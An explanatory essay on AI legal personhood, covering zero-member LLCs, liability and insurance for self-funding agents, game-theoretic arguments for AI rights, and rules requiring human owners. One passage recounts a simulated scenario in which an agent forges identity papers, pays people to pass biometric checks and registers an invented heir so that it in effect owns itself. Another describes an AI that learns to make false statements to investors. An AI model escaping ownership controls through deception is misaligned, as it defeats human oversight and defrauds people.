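Several American states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law excluding AI, algorithms, programs and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it was still pending in April, according to LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026).

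Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons, Fox News reports. A bill in Ohio would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and preventing them from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). None of this would change much for an agent that holds a key, because it can't legally own its money in any state anyway, and a blockchain will carry out its payments in all of them.

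In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost of the organisation The Harder Problem objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years, and suggests that a law could lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. This seems sensible for laws that make claims about consciousness. It matters less for a law that only says who can be a defendant, because a legislature can change that rule whenever it likes, and the Oklahoma bill's sponsor says he mainly wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

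### Bayern's company without members

A law against AI personhood may not help much if a program can use the personality of a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allows this. An LLC (limited liability company) is a legal person that can own property and make contracts, and its owners, called members, usually don't have to pay its debts. Bayern's construction has four steps:

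1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company makes decisions.
3. The agreement requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

If this works, the company owns the money in the wallet, and the program decides how to spend it. The program is still not a legal person, but it can act through the company, which is one. It could rent an office in the company's name, and a cheated customer could sue the company.

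The most obvious difficulty is in the fourth step. Under the model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern treats this as a default rule because the model law doesn't list it among the rules an operating agreement can't change. But the model law also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Arguably, once the last member leaves, the agreement has no parties left, so the clause that prevents dissolution lapses with the rest of it.

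Others have objected that no court would accept such a company, even if the wording allows it. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that a refusal would be easy to get round. For example, two companies could each be the other's only member, so that neither is ever without a member. A court that wanted to stop this would have to decide how much human involvement a company needs, and many ordinary companies have very little. A legislature could solve the problem more cleanly by requiring every chain of ownership to end in a living person.

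Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that the construction works and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest helps most. He also doubted states would ban them, because states compete for company registrations and a company can easily move to another state.

The construction leaves more outside control in place than it seems to. A company has to keep an address where people can deliver legal papers, pay its fees and, in most states, file regular reports. A program could pay a service to do all this, but the state can dissolve the company if these duties aren't met. An agent that makes its money by fraud would probably do better without a company, since it can already receive money anonymously.

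The state laws on AI personhood may not affect Bayern's company, because a court would recognise the company, not the program, as a person. The Ohio bill is more likely to apply because it would ban AI systems from leadership positions, though a lawyer could argue that the program holds no position even if an operating agreement tells the company to obey it.

### A legal person that victims can sue

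A legislature could create a new legal status for programs instead of letting them act through a company. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in 2017, and a group of experts replied in an open letter that it would be ethically and legally inappropriate. Qu and colleagues discuss a narrow version, in which a self-sovereign agent would have no human-like rights, but a court could fine it or order it to stop, a victim could sue it, and it would have to carry insurance or deposit a bond. Their reason is that after years of copying and self-modification, nobody may be able to trace what an agent did back to a particular developer, but the agent and its money would still be there.

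*The Agent Economy* claims that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way", which is true of most programs but not of an agent that funds itself. A $500 fine brings such an agent closer to shutdown, and this may affect the decisions of a model that reads its balance on every turn. The Law Commission similarly mentions that AI systems might behave more safely to avoid liability, as a possible reason to give them legal personality.

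Compulsory insurance would also change which agents can cover their costs. Suppose an agent has a surplus of $2 a day, or $730 a year, and a 1% chance each year of causing $40,000 of harm. An insurer would have to charge at least $400 a year, leaving the agent $330. If the chance were 2%, the premium would be at least $800, and the agent would run at a loss. Without insurance, the same agent would appear profitable, but only because the people it harmed would bear part of its costs.

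### Would rights make AI systems more peaceful?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that, for the safety of humans, the law should let advanced AI systems own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who wrong them. Their argument applies to systems that pursue their own goals and are powerful enough to be a threat, whether or not those systems are conscious.

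Such a system and the people around it must each decide whether to leave the other alone or attack first. For the people, attacking could mean switching the system off. The following table uses invented figures and gives the people's result first and the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by leaving it alone. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

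Salib and Goldstein think contracts can change the result, because they let the two sides gain from years of trade that a war would end. If trade is worth 4 to each side, mutual peace now brings each of them 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The rights therefore give both sides a reason to keep the peace, but don't guarantee that either will trust the other enough to do so.

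The argument also requires the gains from trade to last. An AI system that no longer needs anything from people would lose nothing if trade ended, and by then the law would have protected the property it had accumulated. The argument fits today's self-funding agents poorly, since an agent that sells portraits for $20 can't start a war, though its developer might still want it to be able to own property.

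### The liability shield

Making an agent legally responsible for its own conduct may let the people who profit from it escape responsibility. Suppose a developer takes $50,000 of an agent's earnings, leaves $500 in its wallet, and the agent then causes $40,000 of harm. If the victim can sue only the agent, she gets $500 and the developer keeps the $50,000. The Law Commission lists this danger among the main reasons against legal personality, and Qu and colleagues share the concern.

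Limited companies create the same problem, and the usual answer is to attach conditions. The Law Commission points out that an English company has to register, publish its accounts, and name its directors and the people who control it. An AI system with human owners would probably need to meet similar conditions, but an agent that nobody controls would have no one to name.

Qu and colleagues propose combining two kinds of liability. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's own funds, and anyone who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment would also remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. In the example, the victim would collect $500 from the wallet and $39,500 from the developer. The agent's legal status would then add to what she could recover.

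Who answers for the harm depends largely on how widely courts would interpret "materially enabled". If it includes a host that rented an anonymous customer a server for $3 a day, the host risks a $40,000 claim for a very small profit, and will soon start asking its customers who they are. If it doesn't include hosts, and the developer stays anonymous and takes no profit, the victim can only pursue the money in the agent's wallet, which a court can't force a sealed program to pay out.

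### When the owner dies or loses the key

An agent may also lose its owner by accident. The table shows, for different situations, who can spend the money, who probably owns it, and whom a victim could pursue. National laws vary, and courts have hardly begun to deal with such cases.

| Situation | Who can spend the money | Who probably owns it | Whom a victim could pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner runs the agent and can read the key | The owner and the program | The owner | The owner |
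| The owner has lost access to a sealed agent | The program | Still the owner | The owner, particularly if he was careless |
| The owner has died and the heirs lack the key | The program | The estate, then the heirs | The estate for earlier harm; for later harm it is unclear |
| A company without members owns the agent | The program | The company, if it is valid | The company, up to what it has |
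| Nobody knows who started the agent | The program | Somebody, but nobody can prove it | Perhaps a host or seller |

A person's authority to act for a client generally ends when they learn that the client has died, but an agent program keeps running. The program's money passes to its owner's heirs, who may be unable to spend it or stop the program from spending it. If there are no heirs, the property of someone who dies in England and Wales usually goes to the Crown, which would have the same difficulty. So agents like this usually have a legal owner, but one with no practical control over them.

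Legislators could try to close the gap by defining ownership more broadly. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives defines an owner as any person or company that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. A developer who lost the key would still be an owner, because he created the agent. But if the agent starts a new instance, that instance's immediate creator is a program, which isn't a person under the bill. A court would have to decide whether the human who started the first instance also created the ones several generations later.

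Hu and Fangting's August 2026 comparison with feral animals also bears on liability. A farmer pays for the damage his pigs do, but nobody pays when feral pigs dig up a field. They say the law assigns responsibility by how it classifies an animal, not by what the animal can do. They also point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, and give the example of free-ranging cats, which kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

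The comparison with animals suggests several policies. Laws could forbid people to abandon agents, as they do with pets. Authorities could treat harmful agents like an invasive species and keep them out of exchanges and other services. A rule of capture, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it, could reward people for bringing abandoned agents under control. But this rule fits agents badly because most of them would still have a legal owner. If an agent's owner had died, for example, anyone who took the money in its wallet would be stealing from the owner's heirs. The rule might work if the finder received a fee instead of ownership, as people do for rescuing a ship.

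### A rule that every agent must have a human owner

Hu and Fangting then present a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035, that is meant to keep agents from being abandoned. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

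The standard is meant to fail, and Hu and Fangting worked out how by simulating its attackers and defenders with the help of language models. The first attacks are on the registry. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over her agents. They could also hide a real death and keep collecting the dead owner's income. Worst of all, a rule that transfers a valuable agent as soon as its owner dies gives the heir, or anyone posing as the heir, a reason to kill the owner.

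The defenders respond by requiring more witnesses, a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and stricter proof that owners and heirs are human. Each measure brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. It also makes a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to forge one.

In the last round, an agent appears to follow the rules. It buys identity papers on the black market, pays people to pass the biometric checks, and registers an invented human as its heir. When its real owner dies, the register lists the invented human as the verified owner, and the agent in effect owns itself.

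This ending depends on an agent that can fake a human being well enough to pass every check, and no existing agent has come close. A court, unlike the fictional registry, could also order the owner to appear in person. The more ordinary weakness is that a developer can ignore the standard, as Hu and Fangting acknowledge. A rule about owners would need support from the hosts and stablecoin issuers that an agent pays or depends on. They could refuse to serve any agent whose owner hasn't confirmed within the past year that he is alive and still wants it to run.

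### Responsibility without a theory of agency

Whether AI is a tool doesn't settle what rights it should have. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, calls AI "a man-made tool" and says it should have no more rights than a hammer. He may be right about the rights, but they need a different justification. A dog has its own goals, and its owner still pays when it bites someone. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, although the ship has no goals. The Law Commission notes that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have a form of legal personality, and people can accept this without believing that the river wants anything. In Rome, a master's liability for his slave's debts could be limited to the slave's *peculium*, the property he let the slave manage, although Romans knew that slaves could think.

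So Tennessee's law doesn't show whether self-funding agents have ends of their own, and neither would a law that let people sue them. California's rule applies whether or not agents have such ends, because a court there can accept that a program acted autonomously, in any sense of the word, and still hold the developer responsible.

Even in criminal law, where many crimes require knowledge or intent, courts consider what people knew rather than the program's goals. The Law Commission describes a company whose AI system writes to investors by itself and learns that false statements bring in more money. Under English law, the company commits the relevant offence only if it knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. If no employee read the messages, a prosecutor may be unable to prove either, and the AI can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person. A legislature that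 considers this gap unacceptable could make it an offence to release an agent with its own wallet and no way to shut it down, so that a prosecutor would have to prove only what the developer did.
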